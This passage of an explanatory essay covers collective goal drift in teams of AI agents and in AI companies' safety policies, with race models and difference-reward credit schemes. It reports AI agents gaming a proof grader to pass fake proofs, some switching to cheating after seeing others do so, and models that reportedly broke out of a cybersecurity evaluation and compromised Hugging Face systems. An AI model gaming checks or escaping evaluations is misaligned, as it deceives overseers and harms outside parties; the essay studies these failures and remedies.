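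The grader's score was now 71 out of 71, although only 37 of the proofs were genuine. Clark gives the researchers' count of how the agents behaved:

| Behaviour | Number of agents |
|---|---|
| Used the trick | 9 |
| Hesitated, then used it | 5 |
| Refused and objected | 24 |
| Never noticed | 62 |

The agents who opposed the cheating reportedly outnumbered the cheaters by 24 to 14. They warned one another, complained to the organisers and called for a boycott. One posted, "This conference is a sham!" Several proposed fixes to the grader. All the agents ran on the same underlying model, so agents that share a model don't necessarily copy one another's behaviour.

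The five agents that changed their minds behaved more as collective drift would suggest. One took the "zero credit" warning seriously until it saw the library accept other agents' fake proofs, then decided that the warning "now appears to be a bluff". Others gave up honest work because cheaters kept solving the problems before they could finish.

The objections did not stop the cheating, because nobody was reading them during the run and the agents could not remove a fake proof or penalise whoever had submitted it. Most of the group kept working honestly while the pool of problems emptied. So a group's results can drift from its goal even when most of the members who know what is going wrong object to it. This differs from collective goal drift in the strict sense, where the members see nothing wrong.

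The detailed account covers one run, although tbreak reports that cheaters, converts and whistleblowers also appeared in independent runs. How much of the cheating came from copying is hard to tell from such a run. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (2026) describes an experiment that planted one cheater in networks of 256 agents. Some of the other agents cheated before any of their neighbours had, so agents can also start cheating on their own.

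### Restating the goal

The simplest remedy is to keep reminding every agent of the original goal. The stronger instruction in Arike and colleagues' experiment shows that this can work for one agent under pressure. Menon and colleagues found that when agents took over a drifted record, spelling out the requirements made a large difference to GPT-5-mini but little to most other models. Fourteen of DeepMind's agents broke the rule against cheating, although it was in every agent's instructions.

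The form of a handover matters too. Reid and colleagues recommend replacing free text with fixed fields. In their example, a booking agent receives an employee's travel request with no departure airport and wrongly assumes that the traveller will leave from head office. An empty airport field would have made the agent stop and ask. But fields are better at catching missing information than changed meanings. The library's analyst could easily have entered the changed meaning in a field marked "need".

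Another possibility is an agent whose only job is to keep the work on course toward the goal. Shen, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems*, tested one on questions that required searching for information. It reads the goal and the work so far, and steps in if it decides the work has gone off course. Without special training, it raised the performance of single agents by 1.84 points on average. After training, it raised their performance by 6.66 points while stepping in less than once per task. In a team with five roles, the trained version improved results by 5.34 points, but the untrained version made them worse.

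So it isn't enough to add an agent and tell it to keep the goal in mind. The trained version learned from whether the tasks eventually succeeded, an outside measure that an ordinary reviewer may lack. A supervisor can also develop a narrow goal of its own. Shen, Gong and colleagues describe verifiers that keep rejecting correct answers because their role is to accept only answers beyond doubt.

### Checking against the original

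A final reviewer can catch many more missing requirements by comparing the result with the original request than with what the last agent received. In the earlier example of a job with ten requirements and five handovers, suppose that with either comparison the reviewer restores nine out of ten of the missing requirements it could find. If it compares the result with what the last agent received, it can find only what that agent lost, and the job comes through complete 12% of the time. If it compares the result with the original request, this rises to 80%.

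Reid and colleagues recommend such a check on the final output. They also recommend regularly checking the facts and terms that agents rely on against sources outside the team, and labeling shared files with their origin. In the AI Village, if the file had been labeled as Sonnet's own creation, with no source, it would have been poor evidence for a list. DeepMind's agents similarly proposed comparing each proof with the original statement of the problem.

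The check may still fail if the reviewer misreads the source the same way the others did. Reid and colleagues cite a study of more than 350 language models in which Kim and colleagues found that, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

Li and colleagues propose that software, rather than the agents, check compliance with safety rules. The software would store each rule with its scope and current version, and test every critical action against it before the action takes place. If an agent may change only the login code, the software blocks an attempt to delete a test elsewhere, regardless of what the agent has written in its notes about cleaning up. This requires rules that a program can test, and "do not exploit vulnerable borrowers" is harder to write in that form than "do not delete tests".

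### Testing the whole team

Shen, Zhu and colleagues conclude that safety tests of single agents cannot certify a team built from them. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* says more generally that a group may lack safety properties that its members have. The bank example supports this well, because the same model gave very different advice alone and in a team. The better results with Opus 4.5 suggest that work on individual models still matters, though finding this out required testing the team.

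Developers would also have to repeat a whole-team test after changing a model, adding a role or lengthening the task, because any of these could change the result. They need to decide in advance what a good result is, as Anthropic's researchers did by scoring ethics separately from business.

For the library, a tester could run the team twice with the same door counts but different surveys, one showing that most evening visitors have daytime jobs and the other that hardly any do. If the team gives the same advice both times, it is no longer answering the original question, even if every agent's check passes. The tester needs to know which information should have changed the advice, but not which agent caused the drift.

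## AI companies that set safeguards by what rivals do

The companies that build AI models also adapt to one another. The largest publish safety policies that list the dangerous abilities they test for and the safeguards they require before going further. These policies are meant to keep the risk of a catastrophe low, and each company judges itself by whether its safeguards are good enough. In several policies, that judgment depends partly on how well rivals protect their own models. If every company weakens its safeguards by the same amount, each is still about as careful as the rest, but the public is less safe.

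### What the policies allow

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of ability: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research itself. Each has a "High" threshold and a "Critical" one for more dangerous levels of ability. Before OpenAI releases a model that reaches High, its safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model that reaches Critical needs such safeguards even during development.

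If OpenAI can rigorously confirm that a rival has released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, a clause headed "Marginal risk" allows it to adjust the safeguards it requires of itself in that area. OpenAI must first judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change publicly. It must also stay more protective than the rival and share information to back this up, "in order to avoid a race to the bottom on safety".

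The condition about staying ahead prevents two companies that both follow it from taking turns undercutting each other, because each must keep its safeguards above the other's. A third company could still pull both of them down. Suppose companies A and B have safeguards worth 90 and 80 points out of 100, and company C, which has no such rule, releases a dangerous model with safeguards worth 50. A and B may then drop to just above 50, and if C later drops to 40, they may drop to just above 40. They remain more careful than C, but C's safeguards determine how far theirs can fall. Only the condition about overall risk limits this decline, and its strength depends on the starting point from which OpenAI measures an increase in risk.

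Elsewhere the Framework uses fixed references. One biological threshold compares a model's help with the tools available in 2021, and the thresholds for AI research use 2024 as their baseline. A model can't fall below these thresholds just because rivals' models have become more capable. But when OpenAI's safety advisers decide whether the safeguards are sufficient, they also consider the "baseline risk from other deployments", including rivals' models that have crossed the thresholds. The safeguards required can therefore still depend on what rivals have deployed.

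In August, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI was revising the Framework. On 1 September, OpenAI rated a model as Critical for the first time, because of its cyber abilities, in *Path to Astra*, which still linked to the April 2025 announcement of the Framework.

Anthropic changed its policy more openly. Version 2.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) describes a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk "below acceptable levels". Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, describe the old commitment as one to pause development. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which it "cannot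 commit to following" alone. An appendix sets out what it will do in three situations:

| Situation | What Anthropic commits to |
|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model, or is about to, and there is clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | Match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay until it can |
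| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

Here, Anthropic defines a "highly capable" model as one that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one year.

No row requires a delay when the race is close and one competitor is careless, because the first row does not apply in a close race and the second does not apply if even one competitor is careless. The last row, by contrast, lets one company's improvement raise the standard for another. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, still has an appendix on competitors.

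Google DeepMind made a similar reservation in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework. The company recommended some safeguards for the whole industry, because they do little for society unless other developers adopt them too, and said that whether it adopted them itself might depend on what the others did.

### Small additions and a large total

*Marginal risk* is the extra risk a release creates, given what is already available. It is worth considering because, if anyone can already download a model that explains how to break into a power station, a company that withholds an equally capable model protects hardly anyone.

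The difficulty is that what is already available keeps growing. Suppose the chance of a catastrophic attack in a given year is 1%, and three companies each accept a release if it adds no more than half a percentage point to the risk at that time:

| Release | Risk before | Added by this release | Risk after | Total rise since the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company A's first model | 1.0% | 0.4 | 1.4% | 0.4 |
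| Company B's first model | 1.4% | 0.5 | 1.9% | 0.9 |
| Company C's first model | 1.9% | 0.4 | 2.3% | 1.3 |
| Company A's second model | 2.3% | 0.5 | 2.8% | 1.8 |
| Company B's second model | 2.8% | 0.4 | 3.2% | 2.2 |
| Company C's second model | 3.2% | 0.5 | 3.7% | 2.7 |

Every release passes, even though the risk almost quadruples. If the companies had compared every release with the original 1%, company B's first model would have failed. This is the same mechanism as a target that follows the group's recent results, except that here each company treats the latest level of danger as normal.

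When companies count only marginal risk, they can also all leave out the same risk. Suppose two companies are about to release equally dangerous models. Either model alone would raise the risk by two points, and the second to appear would add nothing. If each company is sure that the other will release its model, each can honestly put its own marginal risk at zero. Both then release, and the risk rises by two points that neither company counted.

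Anthropic defines a marginal risk analysis as an argument that takes into account the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". The word "unavoidably" is important because in the two-company example each release is avoidable, but only if both companies hold back.

The policy does make it harder to rely on this argument without disclosing it. When the argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must explicitly approve the risk report, and the company must explain how its models and safeguards compare with its competitors'. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if the risk it adds is small. In the invented sequence, that would mean publishing the fourth column as well as the third.

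### Racing to the precipice

The best-known model of such a competition is *Racing to the Precipice*, which Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman first published in 2013. In the model, n teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so choosing more safety lowers a team's chance of winning. The winner's AI is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

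A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team wins safely. The number e, called enmity, measures how much the teams mind losing. At e = 1, a rival's safe victory is as bad for a team as a disaster.

Winning depends on a team's score relative to the other teams, so if every team lowers its safety level by 0.2, the same team wins by the same margin, but a disaster is 20 percentage points more likely.

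What the teams choose depends on what they know about capabilities. In equilibrium, where no team can gain by changing only its own choice, the safety levels are as follows, with 1 as the maximum:

- If nobody knows any team's capability, even their own, every team chooses s = μ/(ne).
- If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses s = c/(1 + (n − 1)e).
- If everyone knows everything, the leader chooses s = Δ/e, where Δ is its lead over the runner-up.

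The last formula is the easiest to derive. If the leader chooses s, the runner-up can win only with a safety level below s − Δ. Winning that way is worth almost s − Δ to the runner-up, while letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The runner-up therefore does better by overtaking whenever s is above Δ/e, so a leader that wants to stay in front sets s no higher than that.

Averaging over all possible capabilities gives these chances of disaster:

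| Teams | μ | Enmity | Nobody knows anything | Each knows its own capability | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 0% | 8% | 23% |

More teams and more enmity between them make a disaster more likely. A larger μ makes it less likely, because who wins the race then depends more on skill and less on skimping on safety.

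Surprisingly, the race is safest when teams don't know where they stand. A team in that position that lowers its safety level takes on extra risk in every race it wins, including those it would have won anyway. If it knows the race is close, it can cut safety only when the cut could decide who wins. In the last row, learning about rivals as well as itself nearly triples the danger. In the third row, knowing more reduces the danger, because a leader that knows it is well ahead can be careful without losing its lead.

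In the model, teams compete in one race with one winner, safety always slows them down, and they cannot negotiate. Real companies release one AI system after another, and some safety work makes a system easier to sell. The teams in the model also understand the danger and accept it, so they don't drift without noticing. The model explains why companies might be under pressure to weaken their safeguards, but it isn't evidence that they have.

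### Does it help to stop alone?

In the policy, Anthropic says it made the 2026 change because, if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections "would set the pace" and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. It adds that this has not happened yet but is likely enough to prepare for.

The race model offers only partial support for this. When two teams with e = 1 know each other's capabilities and the leader has an advantage of 0.2, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2 in equilibrium, and the chance of disaster is 80%. If the leader alone insists on full safety whatever happens, it loses the race and is worse off. But the runner-up can then win with a safety level just under 0.8, so the chance of disaster falls to about 20%, which benefits everyone else.

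Suppose that the runner-up always chooses a safety level of 0.1, whatever the leader does. If the leader insists on full safety, the runner-up wins and the chance of disaster is 90%. The leader could win by choosing a level just under 0.3, which would lower that chance to about 70%. So the companies' argument works against a rival that would be careless anyway, but not against one that is careless because it is being chased.

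Critics think the companies themselves are responsible for much of the race. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says the company has aimed since its founding for a "race to the top", in which a company succeeds commercially while making safety something that rivals compete on. The blogger thezvi replies in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic is also racing towards superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, and that this draws others into both races. In thezvi's view, the "top" is still far too low, and a company could set a good example from second place.

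There is some evidence that AI companies raise their standards when they compare themselves with a rival that sets a good example. In a passage that thezvi quotes, Amodei says he asked new recruits to tell the companies they had turned down which of Anthropic's practices had won them over. After a few had done so, he writes, those companies almost always became much more interested in the practice. This is Amodei's own account, and thezvi worries that candidates may praise a practice only because they want the job.

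A pledge can influence rivals only if they expect the company to keep it. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi reports that many outside observers saw the new policy as a broken commitment, and that some concluded such pledges were worthless. Anthropic could answer that a promise it can keep is better than one it would have to abandon under pressure. That seems fair, but the answer would be stronger if the earlier policy had said that the promise depended on other companies.

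### Pauses in 2026

The companies have since held back several times without waiting for their rivals to do the same. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes pausing internal training and holding back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the company needed more time to meet its own safety standards. The September pause covered training and evaluation of its most capable models and came "at a real competitive cost", according to *People must remain in control of the future*, a 30 November statement by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman. Constantin reported in August that new monitoring also added a compute overhead of about 20%.

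Anthropic postponed the main training of its next model from November to January. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that no particular incident prompted the delay and that Anthropic was moving more than 100 technical employees from work on advancing its models to projects that included alignment.

This is evidence against the bleakest reading of the policies. A company that adjusted its safeguards only to match its rivals would have had no reason to stop first. OpenAI seems to have stopped because of its own standards, which it tightened after an incident in July. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, its models broke out of a cybersecurity evaluation and compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems, though Hugging Face had no role in the test. A break-in is a kind of outside measure, because it counts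 as a failure no matter how many other companies have had one.

The pauses are weaker evidence of how companies would act in a closer race. All the accounts come from the companies, and none shows what a company would do if a delay meant losing the lead for good. Altman and Brockman cite what they gave up by pausing as an argument for shared standards, and complain that they make such decisions without knowing whether other labs follow comparable standards. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei calls Anthropic's voluntary measures experiments, not permanent commitments. A six-week delay is also a much smaller sacrifice than the open-ended pause that the older policy could have required.

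### Slowing down together

In September, Amodei argued that AI companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up. Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported him, according to InfoCom's *OpenAI, Anthropic και DeepMind συνεργάζονται για την ασφάλεια της AI* (2026). OpenAI's head of policy, Chris Lehane, said that OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind had already been working on a safety framework for several weeks, but gave no details.

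An agreement to slow down resembles a cartel, and lawyers have warned that coordination between AI labs could count as restricting output and so break American competition law. Amodei suggested that the government consider an exemption for safety, while Lehane thought none was needed. Aidan Gomez, the head of the smaller AI company Cohere, objected that the leading labs could use strict safety rules to protect their lead and set the standards for everyone else. He has a commercial interest in saying so, but the objection is reasonable, because a rule can reduce a shared danger and also keep competitors out.

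President Trump rejected a slowdown, arguing that it would let China get ahead. The companies make the same argument about stopping alone, and in both cases it depends on whether the rival would slow down too.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, asks for legislation. Diario TI reports that he no longer considers self-regulation enough, because one company that refused to comply could endanger the public. He wants regulators to be able to block the training or release of a model that passes a capability threshold without a matching improvement in safety. He also proposes that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to build the next one, except for safety work. A binding rule would remove each company's reason to check what its rivals do before setting its own safeguards. The essay leaves the threshold values to a qualified agency.

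### No agreed measure of the danger

The policies permit collective goal drift, but nobody can currently show that it has happened, because there is no agreed outside measure of the total risk from all the companies' models. Anthropic's move from absolute limits to partly conditional ones changed what it promises, but doesn't establish that the danger rose. The same revision introduced regular risk reports, which could make a rise easier to notice. However, Anthropic writes these reports itself, and outside review is required only when a report covers a highly capable model and omits information that matters to the assessment.

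Counting incidents would help, but the count also depends on how many agents are running and how willing companies are to report incidents. It would miss a danger that has grown but not yet caused harm.

OpenAI has proposed a common measure of capability. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) traces the idea to an essay of 22 November by the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who asked developers to agree on measures of progress and on how much their monitoring must improve before they pass each threshold. OpenAI favours perplexity, used here to rate models instead of messages, alongside other tests. If every company used the same text and kept it out of training, a model's score would not depend on its rivals' scores. But perplexity measures only capability, and the danger also depends on a model's safeguards, so OpenAI would make the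 first threshold depend on whether developers can still monitor what their models are doing.

OpenAI has already begun publishing its perplexity results, although it calls them competitively sensitive. In the race model, knowing rivals' capabilities can make a close race more dangerous, because each team can see how much safety it would have to give up to win. Publishing results is safer if the companies have also agreed not to cross a shared threshold without adequate safeguards. So far they have agreed on neither the threshold nor the test.

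## Scoring each agent by what it adds to the group's goal

Even if the AI companies agreed on a measure of the total danger, each could still judge itself against its rivals. The alternative is to score each company by how much it changes the total. Researchers who train groups of programs have studied this kind of scoring since the 1990s. They usually control every program and choose its reward, so they can test the idea much more easily than a regulator could.

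The best-known version is the *difference reward*, which David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer developed with colleagues at NASA. It is the group's result minus the result the group would have had if one agent had done something standard instead:

difference reward = G(what everyone did) − G(the same, with this agent's action replaced by a standard one).

G is the outside measure of the group's goal. If the standard action is to do nothing, an agent's score is how much G would fall without that agent. Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer (1999), in *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems*, called this "wonderful life utility", after the Frank Capra film in which a man sees what the world would have been like without him.

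For the repair crews, G could be the total number of faults they fix on the first visit. The other two crews' counts appear in both terms, so they cancel. If the standard is the first year's average of 80, a crew that fixes x faults scores x − 80. When all three crews fall to around 50, they all score about −30, although their relative scores have not changed.

### What the score has to do

Wolpert and colleagues wanted an agent's score to have two properties. It should be *factored*, meaning that when only that agent changes its behaviour, the score rises if and only if the group's result rises. It should also have high *learnability*, meaning that it responds strongly to the agent's own action and weakly to everyone else's.

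Difference rewards are always factored because the subtracted term doesn't depend on the agent's action. Changing that action therefore changes the agent's score and the group's result by the same amount. *Improving Search Algorithms by Using Intelligent Coordinates* notes that this holds whatever standard the designer picks.

Scoring every agent by the whole group's result would also be factored, but an agent in a large group could hardly tell whether its own action had raised the result. Subtracting the second term removes much of that noise, just as comparing an agent with its colleagues removes the luck they share. However, according to *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects*, a group in general cannot be factored and also give all its agents perfect learnability.

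A factored score reliably shows a shared decline only if its standard stays fixed. If the telephone company replaced the 80 with the other two crews' current average, a crew's difference reward would be its own count minus that average, which is the old relative score. That score would still rise whenever the crew alone improved, but it could hide a decline shared by all three crews.

### Three scores for one dilemma

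In a prisoner's dilemma, two agents each choose to cooperate or defect. Each earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it earns 5 and the other earns nothing. Suppose the designer wants the highest total, and the standard action is to cooperate:

| This agent | The other | Total | Relative score | Regret | Difference reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | Cooperates | 6 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
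| Defects | Cooperates | 5 | +5 | 0 | −1 |
| Cooperates | Defects | 5 | −5 | 1 | 0 |
| Defects | Defects | 2 | 0 | 0 | −3 |

An agent's relative score is its payoff minus the other agent's, so it is 0 whether both cooperate or both defect. Defecting raises this score whatever the other agent does, just as comparison with the top earner rewarded firms for overproducing.

*Regret* is the most an agent could have earned, given what the other did, minus what it actually earned. When both defect, switching to cooperation would have cut an agent's payoff from 1 to 0, so its regret is 0. When both cooperate, each could have earned 5 instead of 3 by defecting, so each has a regret of 2. Regret is therefore lower at the group's worst outcome than at its best.

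When both agents defect, only the difference reward indicates a problem. If one agent had cooperated, the total would have been 5 instead of 2, so each agent scores 2 − 5 = −3. Cooperation always scores 0 and defection always scores less, so an agent that maximises this score will cooperate.

The two scores of −3 add up to −6, though the pair has lost only 4 points. The first switch to cooperation would add 3 to the total and the second only 1, but each agent's score is calculated as if that agent switched first. An agent can use its difference reward to decide which way to change, but not to work out its share of the loss.

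### Regret when the other agent reacts

Regret doesn't reveal the problem because it is calculated with the other agent's moves held fixed. Suppose the other agent cooperates in the first round and then copies the first agent's previous move. If the first agent defects for 100 rounds, it earns 5 in the first round and 1 in each of the other 99, for a total of 104. Constant cooperation would have earned only 3 against the moves the other agent actually made, so regret is 0. But if the first agent had cooperated in every round, the other agent would have done the same, and the first agent would have earned 300.

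Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, proposed *policy regret* to measure this loss. It is what the best single action would have earned if the other agent had reacted to it throughout, minus what the agent actually earned. Here it is 300 − 104 = 196. They point out that an algorithm can keep its ordinary regret low by "learning how to make its competitors look bad", where the competitors are the alternative strategies. The constant defector does this because its defection provokes the other agent to defect, which makes cooperation worthless.

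No algorithm can guarantee low policy regret against an opponent with unlimited memory, since the opponent might punish it forever for its first move. If the opponent's memory is limited, the agent can repeat each action for longer than that memory and learn from the average reward. With blocks of ten rounds against the copying opponent, cooperation averages 2.7 or 3 per round and defection 1 or 1.4, depending on the agent's action in the previous block, so the agent can learn that cooperation earns more.

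Policy regret, like ordinary regret, can be low even when both agents defect. In *Policy Regret in Repeated Games*, Arora, Dinitz and colleagues (2018) proved that if two players use learning methods that are *stable* and keep ordinary regret low, each player's policy regret per round also shrinks towards zero. A method is stable if a few different moves by the other player would hardly change what it does. In the prisoner's dilemma, every round of cooperation adds 1 or 2 to an agent's ordinary regret, so two such learners end up defecting nearly all the time. Each earns about 1 per round instead of the 3 they would earn by cooperating.

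### A crowded bar and a harmful shortcut

Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer tested difference rewards on a puzzle about a bar that is dull when empty and unpleasant when crowded. In their version, each of 168 agents picks one night a week. A night with y visitors is worth y × e^(−y/6) to the group, which is highest with six visitors, at 2.21. The agents learned from experience which night to choose, and the researchers compared three ways of scoring them:

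| What each agent receives | Typical weekly result for the group at week 2,000 |
|---|---|
| An equal share of its night's value | 3.25 |
| The whole group's result | 6.01 |
| A difference reward | 13.05 |

A seventh visitor lowers a night's value by about 0.03 but still receives a share worth 0.31. Agents rewarded with a share of the night's value therefore keep coming until all seven nights are equally overcrowded. A difference reward instead scores the seventh visitor by its effect on the night's value, about −0.03, so it does better elsewhere.

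Agents that received the whole group's result eventually reached the best outcome, but took about 6,500 weeks, more than 30 times as long as with difference rewards. The choices of the other 167 agents had obscured the effect of each agent's own choice.

Wolpert and Tumer (2011), in *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox*, applied the same idea to routers, the machines that pass data through a network. Routers commonly send data along whichever path is fastest for that data, without accounting for the delay this causes to other traffic. This can cause Braess' paradox, in which adding a link slows down all traffic.

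In one illustration, six drivers choose between two roads connecting the same towns. With three drivers on each road, every trip costs 83. A new shortcut then connects the roads halfway. The first driver to use it saves 2 but joins a stretch that three others already use, and the total cost for all six drivers rises by 26. Once no driver can gain by switching routes, every trip costs 92.

In simulations of this network with four units of traffic, the shortcut raised the average cost from 72.0 to 87.4 when routers chose the lowest-cost path for their own data. When routers learned from an approximate difference reward, the average cost rose only from 72.3 to 73.4. Across all the networks, the cost was up to 32% higher with lowest-cost-path routing.

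These figures overstate how well the learning routers did, because about half of their decisions came from a version of the method that was given the load on every router. Without that information, they did worse than shortest-path routing on one of the larger networks. The bar problem is better evidence for the score itself, because its agents had only their own past rewards to learn from.

### Learning to predict what would have happened

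To use difference rewards, a designer needs a simulator or a formula for the counterfactual result, and has to choose a standard action. *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues, 2017) introduced a method, COMA, that removes both requirements. COMA trains a neural network called a critic to predict the group's future reward from all the agents' actions. An agent's score is the critic's prediction for the action the agent took, minus the average prediction for all the actions it could have taken, weighted by how likely it was to take each.

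They trained teams of units to fight small battles in StarCraft, the predecessor of the game AlphaStar played. In four kinds of battle, COMA won 87%, 81%, 82% and 47% of the time, while a version with a different baseline won 83%, 71%, 76% and 39%. COMA won more often in all four, but the 95% confidence intervals overlapped in all but the third. *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (2024) describes COMA as very influential but no longer widely used, because newer methods tend to do better.

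COMA's baseline depends on how often the agent currently chooses each action. Suppose an agent in the prisoner's dilemma defects 90% of the time and the other agent has just defected. The average total is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 5 = 2.3, so defecting scores −0.3 and cooperating scores +2.7. Training on these scores pushes the agent towards cooperation. But if the agent has settled into defecting every time, the average is 2 and its score is 0. COMA's score is therefore useful for training agents that are still experimenting, but it would not reveal a bad habit that has set in.

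### Credit in teams of language models

Teams of language models often receive one reward for the final answer, which lets an agent free-ride on the others. Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration*, trained pairs in which a Thinker writes reasoning and a Solver uses it to answer a mathematics problem. They also had the Solver answer alone to measure what the Thinker added, and the Thinker gets no reward if the Solver is right either way.

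With the main training algorithm, this method beat a shared reward by 1 to 2.2 percentage points on the MATH500 test for all four models. Results elsewhere were mixed. One model's score fell from 57.5% to 45% on a smaller test, and another's fell from 87.0% to 84.4% on MATH500 under a different algorithm. The method used extra runs, so the comparison did not hold computation equal. It also cannot score the Solver in the same way, because without a Solver there is no answer.

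Li, Tian and colleagues also let the agents rate themselves and each other. An outside check set the reward at +1 for a correct answer or −1 for a wrong one, and the ratings could shift it by at most 0.2. Two agents that praised each other for a wrong answer would therefore still both receive a negative reward. This is a sensible way to use mutual approval, but the results were no more consistent than with the other method.

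Chen, Sun and colleagues (*The Trace Is the State*, 2026) replace one message at a time instead of removing an agent. Their method, C3, goes back to the point where an agent wrote a message, has the agent write alternatives, and reruns the rest of the team's work from each one. Suppose one plan leads to a correct answer in three runs out of four and another in one out of four. The first plan gets a credit of 0.75 − 0.25 = +0.5, and the second gets −0.5.

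C3 ranked alternative messages much more accurately than a critic trained on the same runs. Its rankings correlated at 0.69 with those from a more thorough set of reruns, compared with 0.29 for the critic's, and two such thorough sets correlated with each other at only 0.73. A two-agent team trained with C3 scored 82.8% on MATH500, compared with 74.5% for a team trained with a shared score and 69.3% for one trained with a critic. Those teams had to keep their answers short. When Chen and colleagues allowed longer answers, training with C3 improved on the untrained model by 2.3 points across four tests, and training with a critic improved on it by 1.2.

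In longer chains, the first agent's credit became mostly noise. When Chen and colleagues split the reruns into two halves, the rankings from each half correlated at 0.64 for a team of two and at 0.01 for a chain of ten. The first agent in the long chain only read the problem, and the wording of its message made little difference to the answer. Reruns also require a complete record of everything that affects the outcome, and a team that has emailed a customer can't undo the email's effect on that customer.

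Like COMA, C3 compares what an agent did with what it might have done instead. If both plans contain the same misunderstanding and all eight runs fail, both get a credit of 0. They would also get 0 if all eight runs succeeded, so developers still need to watch the team's overall success rate.

Scoring each role can also show that a team has members it doesn't need. *At Equal Inference Cost* (Dylan, Brennan and colleagues, 2026) studied a planner, an executor and a critic, all running on one small model, in simulated household tasks. The team succeeded on 76.9% of tasks and a single agent on 75.4%, a difference that could easily be due to chance, while the team made 1.8 times as many calls to the model. All the measurable benefit came from the executor.

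### When the group's measure is wrong

All these methods take G as given. If the library's team earned its reward whenever the reviewer approved the report, accurate credit would teach the data agent to supply door counts more reliably, which would only help the team pursue the wrong goal faster.

The choice of G can reverse the sign of an agent's difference reward. Suppose the three firms that sell the same product each make 30 units and no profit, and the standard action is to make 15 units, a firm's share of a cartel's output. If G is the firms' total profit, each firm's difference reward is 0 − 1,125 = −1,125. If G also includes the buyers' gain, the reward is 4,050 − 3,937.5 = +112.5. Firms that maximised the reward based on profit alone would cut their output to the cartel's level.

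The bar has a similar problem. G is highest when six agents attend on each of six nights and the other 132 crowd into the seventh. None of the 132 can raise G by moving to another night, so difference rewards keep them there. Anyone who wanted most visitors to enjoy the evening would have to replace G with another measure.

Difference rewards can also fail when G is right, because each one measures the effect of changing only one agent's action. An AI company's marginal risk is in effect a difference reward, with "do not release" as the standard action. The two companies with equally dangerous models would therefore both score 0, although together they could have prevented the whole two-point rise in risk.

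The *Shapley value* handles this case better. It averages an agent's contribution across every order in which the agents could have joined the group, so each company would be responsible for one point. Chen and colleagues list a 2026 method called SHARP that uses Shapley values for teams of language models. Calculating the values exactly requires the result for every possible sub-team, and ten agents can form 1,024 of them, counting the empty one.

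Someone also needs the authority to set the scores. A developer has that authority over the agents it trains, but independent drivers have no reason to care about a score that counts other people's delays. Wolpert and Tumer mention tolls as one way to change what such agents want. The first driver to use the shortcut saves 2 and adds 28 to the others' delays, so a toll of 28 would remove the incentive to use it. A regulator could in principle charge AI companies for the danger they add, but it would first have to estimate that danger, including how each company's rivals would have reacted if it had held back.
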